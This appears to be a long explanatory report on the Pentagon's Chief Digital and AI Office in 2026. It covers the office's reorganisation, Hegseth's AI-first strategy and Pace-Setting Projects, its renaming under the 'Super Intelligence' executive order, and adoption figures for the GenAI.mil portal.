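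Their main example was the office's work on joint command and control. They wrote that its technologists had worked directly with military users and senior leaders, produced a first version in 18 months and deployed it worldwide six months later. Plumb had an interest in defending the arrangement she had worked under, and the first version was more modest than this suggests, since it mostly connected existing systems. Plumb and Horowitz also complained that the department's new contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic were stuck in "experimentation mode". The department had signed those contracts while the office still reported to Feinberg, the deputy secretary, so direct access to him had not prevented the problem.

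### What Congress could do about it

Feinberg did not need permission from Congress, because the law had guaranteed the office's place under the deputy secretary for only two years. The Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, called the realignment "an effective demotion." It said Congress could respond by having the head of the GAO study how different reporting lines affect the department's ability to field AI safely and quickly, or by passing a law that set the office's place in the hierarchy.

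Congress had already done this for the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which helps the military buy commercial technology. The unit had also once been under the research and engineering office, and senior officials reportedly said the arrangement "impeded its influence". The defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 required the unit's director to report to the secretary "without intervening authority".

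That law soon gave the DIU protection that the CDAO lacked. In January 2026, Hegseth put Michael in charge of supervising the DIU's administration and resources, subject to the director's legal rights. In October, the unit's acting director, Travis Metz, still reported directly to Hegseth as a principal staff assistant (Vincent, 2026, *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’*).

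### The AI strategy of January 2026

Hegseth signed the strategy on 9 January 2026, nearly three months after Michael was supposed to deliver one. He presented it three days later in a speech at SpaceX in Texas, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). His stated aim was an "AI-first" fighting force. By this he meant that the department should rebuild each procedure the way people would have designed it if they had had today's AI, rather than simply add AI to the existing one.

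The 2023 strategy had treated good data as the starting point, but Hegseth put speed first. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He kept the term "responsible AI" but redefined it in his speech as AI that is "objectively truthful" and that the department uses securely and within the law (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). He also wanted new contract terms that would prevent AI companies from forbidding any lawful military use.

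The strategy gave the CDAO some substantial powers. The office could order any part of the department to release data to cleared users with a valid purpose. An organisation that refused had seven days to justify the refusal to Michael, who could overrule it or take the matter to the deputy secretary. The office also had to make new commercial models available to the department's users within 30 days of public release.

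But Hegseth gave the broadest power to Michael, the under secretary. He was to hold a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not set by law, including rules on testing, contracting and hiring. This power was stronger than the DDS's old right to request waivers.

### The seven Pace-Setting Projects

Hegseth chose seven "Pace-Setting Projects" to show what the new approach could do. The CDAO's first task under the strategy was to provide the data, computing and other foundations the projects needed. Each project had a single leader and a partner organisation that would use the result. Several involve agents, AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence.

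| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Bring elite military units and technology companies together to find, test and spread new ways of fighting with AI and against it, starting with drone swarms |
| Agent Network | Develop agents that help commanders manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target |
| Ender's Foundry | Improve military simulations with AI so that American forces can keep ahead of opponents who also use it |
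| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into new weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Replace fixed military postures meant to deter an enemy with "dynamic pressure" whose results officials can interpret |
| GenAI.mil | Give the department's three million personnel access to leading commercial AI models at every level of classification |
| Enterprise Agents | Work out a quick and secure method for building agents that do administrative work |

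Project Grant is the least clearly defined. The strategy describes it in one sentence, which does not explain what kind of pressure the department would apply or how AI would help measure the effect.

The project leaders had to show progress to Michael and the deputy secretary every month. A user outside the development team was to give a first demonstration of each project within six months, by 9 July 2026. The CDAO was to measure how quickly the projects reached users and how much difference they made. Hegseth wanted future funding to depend mainly on measures of use and effect.

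Every service, command and agency in the department also had 30 days to choose at least three projects of its own to run in the same way and to give the CDAO an up-to-date catalogue of its data. Each service chief and combatant commander had to appoint an official to bring AI into planning and experiments. Plans for hiring AI specialists were due within 60 days. The CDAO had 90 days to write tests of whether commercial models gave objective answers. Hegseth also warned that exercises without a meaningful role for AI could lose funding.

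### One of six innovation organisations

Hegseth signed a second memo on the same day, *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (Department of War, 2026). It made Michael the department's only chief technology officer and gave him the lead over six organisations, including the CDAO, the DIU and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military research. Hegseth also replaced three innovation committees with a single group under Michael.

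Of the six organisations, DARPA was assigned new technology, the DIU commercial products, and the Strategic Capabilities Office new ways of using weapons. The CDAO became a "horizontal enabler" that would supply AI and data infrastructure for all of this work. Michael was to review each of the six within 180 days, and then every year, to make sure that it "earns its place".

Mike Brown, a former director of the DIU, welcomed the changes. The Pentagon had let "1,000 flowers bloom, and it became confusing", he said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, thought the department was making the CDAO focus more on data and less on running every AI program. He compared AI to electricity, which many systems need but which does not need its own program, and wondered whether the department would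 have the discipline to stick to that approach.

However, the strategy also gave the CDAO a set of named AI projects to advance. The office's structure in mid-2026 reflected both roles. According to the CDAO's website, its three mission areas matched the three groups into which Hegseth had divided the projects. Davey Gibian was the deputy for warfighting, Rob Malpass was the deputy for intelligence, and David Jin was the acting deputy for enterprise work, which covers the department's business and administration. A fourth deputy, Kaleb Redden, handled policy.

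The two big platforms had their own program directors, Colonel Molly Solsbury for the Maven Smart System and Liz Chirico for the War Data Platform, the successor to Advana. Andrew Mapes, the acting principal deputy, oversaw both the platforms and the Pace-Setting Projects under Stanley. Vincent reported that by late November, the website named only Stanley and Mapes.

### Progress by late 2026

GenAI.mil was the furthest along, partly because it opened in December 2025, before Hegseth signed the strategy. It had 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026).

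Swarm Forge also had a head start. On 8 January 2026, the day before the strategy's date, the military demonstrated a drone swarm at Camp Blanding in Florida. An official told DefenseScoop (2026) that a single operator commanded three types of armed drone over a shared communication system, and that the drones struck their targets almost at once. The official called it the first armed drone swarm on American soil.

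According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026), the CDAO then asked companies for swarms of at least four drones that could find and attack targets with little help from an operator, though still under "meaningful human command". The drones' control systems had to come from more than one company and work while an enemy jammed GPS and radio links. The swarm had to keep going if it lost any one drone. The office planned to test the entries at a "Crucible" event on 22–26 June and hold further events every three months. It aimed to have complete packages of drones, software and tactics ready for military units within 90 days.

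By July, the CDAO's website listed Swarm Forge, a partnership with Special Operations Command, among the office's achievements of 2026. According to the website, the project took new drones from development to trained operators in 90 days, the target the office had set in the spring. The claim is hard to check because the website does not name the drones or the units that received them.

The department launched Agent Network in June with the commands responsible for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options "within seconds". Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, and a newer company, Lumbra, supply the technology, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Officials said the agents would not choose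 or strike targets on their own and that commanders would make every decision. But Defense One (2026) reported continuing concerns about the power of such agents and how to govern them.

The project was unfinished at launch. According to the office's website, it would proceed in phases, beginning with a common framework for agents and deploying the first targeting agents within a year.

There is much less public evidence on the other four projects. In June, the CDAO helped the Navy hold a four-day hackathon in San Diego, where military staff and technology companies were to build software to support projects such as Open Arsenal and Enterprise Agents. In a May interview, Mapes described only the aims of Ender's Foundry and Project Grant.

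*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations and had made no statement about the status of the projects. The second claim is slightly overstated, since the department had announced the launch of Agent Network in June and the CDAO had described Swarm Forge on its website. But neither provided the evidence Hegseth had asked for, a demonstration by each system's intended users. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that the department had removed obstacles to adopting AI without building up the staff and means of evaluation it needed to adopt AI widely.

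### Did the move speed the office up?

Mapes, who was running the office's daily work under Stanley, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had if anything made AI "more prominent", despite worries about its lower place in the hierarchy. He said the office could now concentrate on delivering tools because, for example, it no longer had to maintain its own business office. Mapes worked for Michael, so he was unlikely to criticise the arrangement in public, and savings on administration are weak evidence of how fast soldiers get useful software.

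Shanahan had feared the armed forces would conclude that AI was not a priority. Five months later, Secretary of Defense Hegseth made AI a priority in a strategy addressed to every senior leader in the department, and he required monthly reports to his deputy. The office did not regain its old position, however. Its influence depended on Hegseth's interest in AI and on Michael's authority, and a later secretary or under secretary might be less interested in AI or the office.

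The evidence on speed is less favourable. Hegseth said on 12 January that xAI's model, Grok, would join GenAI.mil "later this month". It arrived on 31 August, together with ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), which was far longer than the 30 days the strategy allowed for new models. The delay and the missed demonstrations fit Plumb and Horowitz's prediction of a slower process, but neither shows that the new reporting line was the cause. The office had also missed deadlines when it reported to the deputy secretary, and it had since lost many experienced staff.

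The reorganisation also did not settle the office's relations with the rest of the department. Michael can resolve disputes between the CDAO and his own researchers, but the services and the commands do not work for him. In October 2026, the GAO found that the office still had trouble collaborating, and recommended that it define who does what in the forum where officials discuss responsible AI and how often that forum should meet.

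## What changed when the office was renamed in November 2026?

The Defense Department gave the office a new name, logo and web address on 13 November 2026. The office kept its programs and contracts, and the laws that govern it stayed the same. The new name followed from an order Trump had signed six weeks earlier, directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The office's website soon listed only two leaders. When a reporter asked who was running the Maven Smart System, the office's software for intelligence, targeting and command, the Pentagon would not say.

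### The executive order of 29 September

Trump announced the term "super intelligence" in a speech to the United Nations on 22 September and promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in, according to *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026). He then held a vote on Truth Social, in which "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports. There may have been more than one vote, as *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (Newsroom America, 2026) mentions a poll on X in which the alternatives included "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence".

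A week after the speech, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs departments and agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy documents and other documents that are not laws. Vincent also lists job titles. Agencies must comply only to the "maximum extent permitted by law".

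The executive order applies to new documents. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording unless someone with the authority to amend them does, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

The order gives Super Intelligence the same definition that Congress gave artificial intelligence in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act: a machine-based system that works towards objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. This definition is broad enough to cover both a program that predicts engine failures from maintenance records and the most capable chatbot.

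Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a separate legal definition of "super intelligence". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?* (2026), the proposal must include draft language for the federal definition, possible changes to the laws that now refer to AI, and any further action the president should take.

Kratsios's deadline was 28 November, but he does not appear to have published a proposal by early December. Giella (2026) still gave the borrowed definition on 6 December in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Kratsios may have submitted a proposal privately by the deadline, since neither Wiley nor Dickey mentions a requirement to publish it.

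Wiley expected the proposal to build on a speech that Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Kratsios described AI's benefits for growth, science and national competitiveness, and argued against new international bodies that could hold back innovation. The speech set out a policy on AI but gave little indication of which systems a new definition would include.

### The announcement of 13 November

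The Pentagon took a while to adopt the new vocabulary. It used the old terms to announce Project Meridian the day after Trump signed the order, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth still said "AI" in an interview on 3 October, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

When the department renamed the office, it also launched a logo and renamed the office's social media accounts. The website moved from AI.mil to SI.mil, which became the single address for public information and for companies that want to sell to the office or work with it. The department said it would adopt the new name across its digital systems, software and subordinate headquarters over the following weeks.

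The office's mission was now to use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to secure military superiority in every domain. The announcement called for an "SI-First" force, a change from the "AI-first" force in Hegseth's January strategy. Cameron Stanley, who had led the office since January, called the change "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going". "We have moved beyond experimental prototypes," he said, according to Newsroom America.

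Stanley's remark about prototypes fits some of the office's programs better than others. GenAI.mil was already in wide use, but Agent Network had only started in June.

The department promised that existing programs, requests for bids and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted under the new banner". Companies already bidding for work did not have to start again, and headquarters that used the office's software could keep using it. The people Vincent interviewed eleven days later complained about missing information rather than interrupted services.

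The announcement named two programs that the office supports: the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform, which is the department's shared store of data and analysis tools. Newsroom America's account does not mention GenAI.mil. The omission probably reflects how the department classifies its programs more than any change of ownership. GenAI.mil appears in the office's history and is one of the Pace-Setting Projects, while Maven and the War Data Platform are long-running platforms with their own program directors. GenAI.mil would also have been awkward to mention because its name contains the term that Trump had told agencies to drop.

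### What the law still says

The department can rename the office more freely than it can rename itself, because a deputy secretary's memo, rather than a law, established the CDAO. But neither the order nor the announcement changed the documents that give the office its powers.

The most important of these is the charter of November 2024, which assigns those powers to the chief digital and artificial intelligence officer. The order exempts older documents, so the charter stays valid under its old title until the department replaces it. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2021 is even older and refers to the JAIC and "any successor".

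The department's inspector general found that the department was slow to update its paperwork after the 2022 merger. Anyone tracing the office's authority may now have to look under three sets of names.

Outside the government, the main effect is that organisations have to work with both "SI" and "AI". A software company might answer a Pentagon request for "SI" tools, sign a contract whose standard clauses say "AI", and follow state laws that also say "AI". On 30 September, the day after Trump's order, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it, Giella reported. Wiley warned that the federal term could also come to differ from the wording of international standards and companies' own compliance rules.

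For now the problem is easy to manage, because the order makes the two terms equivalent and a contract can do the same in a sentence. It would become harder if Kratsios proposed a definition that covered more or fewer systems than the present one and Congress passed it. "SI" and "AI" would then no longer be synonyms, and readers would have to work out which meaning was intended in every document written in the meantime. Dickey already advises organisations not to assume that the terms refer to the same systems in every legal setting.

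Congress may not adopt "SI" as a general term for artificial intelligence. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, wrote on 1 December that Congress would not use it that way starting the following year. He would use it only for a frontier model that was close to superintelligence or had reached it.

### What researchers mean by superintelligence

Lieu was referring to the older meaning of the word. Researchers and AI companies use "superintelligence", usually written as one word, for an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. It would be better than the leading specialists at physics, law, military planning and persuasion, so a system that beats every human only at chess does not qualify. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

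Much of the interest in superintelligence comes from whether people could control it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that it was coming soon, and wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity staying in control of machines a thousand times more capable than people in every field.

The order comes close to saying that superintelligence has already arrived, and a reader could easily take it that way. Its introduction states that today's leading systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and that their continuing progress is bringing about "a new era of Super Intelligence".

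However, the order contains no claim that any system outperforms people in every field, and no test that a system would have to pass. The part with practical effect applies the new name to everything that the law already called AI, including software far less capable than a person, such as a program that predicts engine failures. The name therefore does not show that a machine has surpassed the human mind.

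A bill in Congress shows how much the two meanings differ. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also includes any AI system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

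This definition sets a lower bar than the researchers' because a system would only have to match people, but it is still much narrower than the order's. The bill would punish attempts to get around the ban with up to 20 years in prison. If the bill became law, people could be prosecuted for building "Artificial Superintelligence" while the government promoted "Super Intelligence" under the order's broader definition.

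### The case for the new name, and the case against it

Trump objects mainly to the word "artificial", which he told the UN made the technology sound fake. "It's not artificial, it's super," he said on 4 December, according to Giella. He also said that people were already using the new term and that it was "much more accurate". But he added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

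In its fact sheet on the order, the White House says the name "artificial intelligence" implies that these tools merely copy human thinking, as Stanciuc reported. The computer scientist John McCarthy coined the name in 1955, in a proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. According to the order, the technology has since far exceeded what people then had in mind, and it now amplifies human ingenuity and makes new achievements possible in science and medicine. Trump and his staff also suggested that an official term would commit the government to developing the technology as fast as possible, to stay ahead of America's adversaries.

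Guy Zidkia, who founded mylo AI, saw merit in the new term. He told Giella that it acknowledged the industry's move from specialised algorithms to more versatile systems. But he also described superintelligence as the next stage of AI, so even he treats the name as a forecast. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, found experts who called the term more aspirational than accurate.

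"Artificial" can mean "fake" as well as "made by people", and whoever coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 could not have anticipated today's systems. These are reasons to drop "artificial", but a more neutral replacement than "super" would have addressed them just as well. The strategic argument is weaker, because the Pentagon had already made AI a priority in January under the old name, and its difficulties since then have been with deadlines, staff and evaluation.

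Critics mostly object that the term already had a meaning. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out right after the UN speech that Trump was rebranding AI with an existing term of art. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) made the same objection and noted that the change came as the industry was growing more worried about the dangers of advanced AI.

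Because the office's name overlaps with "superintelligence", the researchers' word for machines that surpass human beings, an official who wants to write a rule about such machines now needs another word for them. A citizen who reads that the Pentagon has a Super Intelligence Office may reasonably conclude that it has such machines. The difference in spelling does little to help. Trump's version is two capitalised words, but the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, mistakenly used the researchers' word in a press release after the order.

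MIT Technology Review raised a different concern, that the term could become a test of political loyalty. Trump gave some grounds for this when he described people who still say "artificial intelligence" as "the enemy" and, on 27 October, attacked The Wall Street Journal for not using his term. But his order binds only the executive branch, and Hegseth's lapse in October suggests that using the term was not a strict test in the first few days.

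According to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Trump Order Renames "Artificial Intelligence" as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), Trump signed the order at a White House lunch with leaders of the AI industry. They did not object in public, and WIRED argued that their silence let him claim they had approved of the idea.

It is not clear what the technology executives signed. Stanciuc described a document on Trump's Truth Social account, subtitled "Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence", with the signatures of Trump and six technology leaders, including Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the executives had signed a separate accord. In either case, an executive order needs only the president's signature to take effect.

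### Uneven use across the government

Giella found that ten weeks after the order, officials were mostly complying, but some of the largest departments were using both "AI" and "Super Intelligence". The State Department had issued some of the most thorough instructions. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes an internal cable that extended the term to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but left legal language and historical records alone. Even so, the department's web page on Pax Silica, an economic security initiative to strengthen the AI supply chain, called it a flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times.

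The Energy Department announced research awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names. One was the Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization, or MAESTRO.

Other agencies handled the change differently. The National Institutes of Health put banners on its website warning visitors that they might see both terms. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary standards for AI, said it was working to update its communications. Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked companies for "SI-powered" surveillance of detention centres. The Department of Health and Human Services had not used the new term in its press releases by early November.

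The Pentagon went further than most agencies by renaming an entire organisation, which made the office one of the most visible results of the order. Agencies that only edited their web pages were following the same order.

### Who runs Maven?

The office kept changing its website after the announcement. In the middle of the year, the site named the office's deputies and program directors, but by the week of 24 November its leadership page listed only Stanley and his principal deputy, Mapes. Vincent reported that the redesign also removed basic information about the office's current priorities and structure.

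An anonymous source said that Colonel Molly Solsbury, an Army officer, was no longer Maven's program director and that several other senior posts were unfilled. DefenseScoop had reported the appointment of a new director in August, so Solsbury had not been in the job long. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who held the post or what Solsbury was now doing, and they provided no updated list of the office's leaders. The department had earlier released an organisation chart, but it dates from February 2025, before Stanley's appointment and the office's move under Michael.

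Savan Kong, who was the department's first chief experience officer and now runs an AI company, accepted that new teams reorganise. "But who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail," he said. He argued that openness about leadership builds trust during a transition, and that removing the information made a hard one harder. Kong and others told Vincent that companies, Congress and the troops who depend on the office's tools need to know who is accountable for them. A former military official warned that secrecy raised the risk of someone misusing AI, which has a growing role in planning and carrying out missions.

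Some of this may have innocent explanations. The office was still redesigning its website, so the missing names could return, and military officers change posts regularly. The only account of Solsbury's departure and the vacancies comes from one unnamed source. There is also no evidence that the renaming caused them, and the office had already been losing senior people since early 2025.

The Pentagon's refusal to answer is harder to explain. It had published the name of Maven's director a few months earlier, so the name was evidently not a secret. The timing was also awkward, because the department's leaders had ordered the office to turn Maven into a program of record, which needs a responsible manager, and by late November the public could not find out who that manager was.

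## What is GenAI.mil, and how much is it used?

GenAI.mil is the Defense Department's portal where staff use commercial AI models for unclassified office work. It opened on 9 December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini and has also offered ChatGPT and Grok since 31 August 2026. About three million military personnel, civilians and contractors can log in. More than half have done so at least once, and officials think about half a million use it almost every day.

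### From login to finished document

A Marine sergeant could use GenAI.mil to turn three long supply documents into a two-page briefing. She would need access to NIPRNet, the department's unclassified network, and her common access card, the smart card that serves as military identification (Lopez, 2025, *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*). She would also need a government computer, because Marines may not use the portal on a personal phone or laptop.

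She then has to work out whether she may upload the documents. A green banner at the top of the page reminds users what they can share. The portal's IL5 authorisation lets her upload supply records that are sensitive but unclassified. She may not upload anything classified, or protected health information such as medical records.

The rules on personal data have loosened. In January 2026, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) barred all personally identifiable information. Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a guidance page for Marines, now cites an authorisation, received on 29 November, that allows 36 categories of it, including Social Security numbers, biometrics and religious preference. The authorisation also allows "medical information" but health records are still forbidden, and a clerk handling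 a sick-leave request may find it hard to tell the two apart.

Next the sergeant picks a model, a choice the department leaves to her. One defense official told Nextgov/FCW that they liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, suggests that users can also put the same question to all three models for a "first, second and third opinion".

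She uploads her files and asks for the briefing. The portal uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a set of documents and gives them to the model as the basis for its answer. This makes invented facts less likely but does not rule them out. She can also let the model consult the web, or set it a longer "deep research" task. To check a regulation, she can search more than 50,000 defence policy documents with GAMECHANGER, which the CDAO moved to the portal in June (CDAO, 2026).

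Her prompts and files stay separate from the companies' public services. The defense official told Nextgov/FCW that engineers had built a separate environment because this kind of information "cannot be on a commercial model". OpenAI does not train its models on data from the military version of ChatGPT, according to *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Google runs government work on the same infrastructure as its commercial business but separates the two with software.

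It is less clear who inside the department can read a user's prompts, or how long the department keeps them. Staff were asking about this in December 2025. The Marine guidance says chat histories persist but gives no retention period.

Hegseth ordered everyone using GenAI.mil to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use", according to eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google’s Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers*. The Marine Corps holds users accountable for what they produce with it.

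Officials at OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov/FCW that they did not want to use the portal's models for combat. OpenAI added that ChatGPT was poorly suited to combat anyway because it needs a connection and a lot of computing power. This preference isn't binding, since the department insists on the right to use commercial models for any lawful purpose.

### The tools it replaced

The military had been using large language models for more than two years when GenAI.mil opened. The best-known in-house tool was NIPRGPT, a chatbot that the Air Force Research Laboratory developed in Rome, New York. It answered questions and helped with letters, background papers and computer code, at no extra cost to the user's unit, according to the laboratory's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT*. The Army had CamoGPT, and some staff used AskSage.

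NIPRGPT already had many of GenAI.mil's functions. It kept chat histories, accepted the same types of files and answered questions using uploaded documents, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Communicating the Availability of Authorized NIPR and SIPR LLM Capabilities*. GenAI.mil's main advantages were its commercial models and the attention it got from the department's leaders.

By 2 February all but one of the military services had declared GenAI.mil their preferred AI platform, DefenseScoop reported. The Navy ordered its organisations, including the Marine Corps, to move to the portal by 30 April, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). The Marine Corps told its staff that NIPRGPT was closing but let them keep using CamoGPT for approved purposes. Marine commands now need permission from headquarters to buy or build other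 such tools.

### Which models, and when

CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) announced Gemini for Government as the first model on the portal. A menu on the site listed Grok, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude as coming soon. Claude was never added, because Anthropic and the department fell out over limits on its use.

Google's new models have reached GenAI.mil faster over time. The department added Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash in late April 2026, according to *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026). Commercial customers had received 3.1 Pro about eight weeks earlier. Gemini 3.5 Flash later reached the portal on the day of its public release, according to *GenAI.mil*, a Google-sponsored AFCEA article. Jonathan Hudgins, a manager at Google, attributed the speed to shared infrastructure, which means the company does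 not have to set up each model again in a separate government data centre.

ChatGPT took much longer. OpenAI announced on 9 February that it was joining the portal (OpenAI, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026), and work on a version for sensitive data began that month. In June the company expected to launch it in "early July" (Kelley and Konkel, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'*, 2026), but it did not open until 31 August.

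A former defense official who took part in such preparations described them to Nextgov/FCW as "arduous". Staff have to find computing capacity, keep track of users and their security conditions, assemble the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, builds the environment, and the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get into it or the model could get out.

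ChatGPT Mil offers chat, file storage, project folders and custom versions of the chatbot for repeated tasks, according to the Department of War. It launched with GPT-5.4 Terra, although OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Terra. A person familiar with the company's work told Vincent that the newer model would follow soon. Grok for Government arrived on the same day from Starshield AI, part of the company that Elon Musk formed by merging SpaceX and xAI. Grok users can choose between fast answers and slower, more thorough reasoning, and can save a procedure as a "playbook" for others to use. In late September the portal still offered models from the same three companies.

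### The 100,000 agents

In March 2026 Google began introducing AI agents for routine jobs on the department's unclassified networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). Staff build their own agents with a Google tool called Agent Designer by describing in ordinary language what they want done. Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, said anyone could use it, "be they technical or not".

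If the Marine sergeant had to write her briefing every week, for example, she could describe the steps once: read the new supply documents, pick out the shortages and fill in the template. The agent could then work through the steps without a new prompt for each one.

On 23 April Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary in the research and engineering directorate, said that users had built 100,000 agents in two weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). Two months later the CDAO put the number at "hundreds of thousands". These figures count every agent created, including any that were made in a training session and never opened again, so they do not show how many work well or are still in use.

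Hudgins, who is also an Air Force Reserve officer, said the agents he saw were generally doing low-risk administrative work and that people still reviewed the output. His colleague Joshua Marcuse expected new security problems when agents from different commands began to interact. Turnover is another difficulty, because military staff often change jobs every two or three years, and an agent that one person built around their own habits may be of little use to a successor.

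### Extending the models to classified networks

The January 2026 strategy promised commercial models at every level of classification, but GenAI.mil began with unclassified work. Michael told Bloomberg Government in March that most users were on unclassified networks and that classified and top secret networks would follow.

James Mazol, Michael's deputy, repeated the plan on 22 September, saying the department would bring frontier models to its secret and top secret networks and to special access programs (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). These programs protect particularly sensitive secrets, such as those of a new weapon, and even people who already hold a clearance need specific approval for access. Mazol gave no dates in the remarks Harper reported.

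The move requires new infrastructure as well as new permissions. Michael said in June that classified work needs an "air-gapped" cloud, one physically cut off from other systems. The department therefore cannot simply extend the arrangement that lets Google run sensitive unclassified work on its commercial infrastructure.

### How many people use it?

Officials have given many figures for the portal's use, not all of which measure the same thing. The percentages below assume a workforce of three million, the department's usual figure.

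| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counts | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 1.1 million | Unique users since the launch | 37% |
| 23 April | 1.2 million (Glassman) | "Discrete" users | 40% |
| 23 April | More than 1.3 million (Kliger) | People "actively" using it | 43% |
| 12 June | 1.5 million (Michael) | People "using AI every day" | 50% |
| 23 June | More than 1.6 million (CDAO) | People who "have used" it | 53% |
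| 2 July | Almost 1.7 million | Users, with no period given | 57% |
| 31 August | More than 1.7 million | Unique users since the launch | 57% |
| 22 September | 1.7 million (Mazol) | People who have used it | 57% |
| 22 September | About 500,000 (Mazol) | People who use it almost every day | 17% |
| 24 September | More than 2 million | Users in one week | 67% |

Most of these figures are running totals of everyone who has ever used the portal, so they can only rise, and they include people who visited only once. MeriTalk describes the August figure as the number of unique users who had joined since the launch. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, and Edwards gave about the same number in early July, so either the total hardly rose between early July and August or officials were repeating an old count.

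The figure for June caused the most confusion. Michael said that 1.5 million people out of 3.5 million were "using AI every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). His larger workforce figure lowers the share to 43%. He was almost certainly giving the running total of users, not the daily number. The figure falls between Kliger's 1.3 million in April and the CDAO's 1.6 million later in June, and in September Mazol counted only half a million people who used generative AI nearly every day. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported "1.5 million daily users", which was a fair reading of Michael's words.

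The number of prompts also casts doubt on the daily figure. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported an official post from May that gave a total of more than 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users, or about 44 each. In June, Hegseth put the total at more than 77 million. If 1.5 million people had each sent one prompt every working day, they would have reached that total in about ten weeks. The portal took roughly six months, with at least a million users for most of that time.

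*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the highest count, which came from the Pentagon's top AI officer. It is hard to reconcile with Mazol's figure of 1.7 million people who had ever used the portal. Mazol may have quoted an old total that left out people who joined after ChatGPT and Grok were added, or the weekly count may measure something other than individuals, such as separate accounts for each model. The department has not explained the difference.

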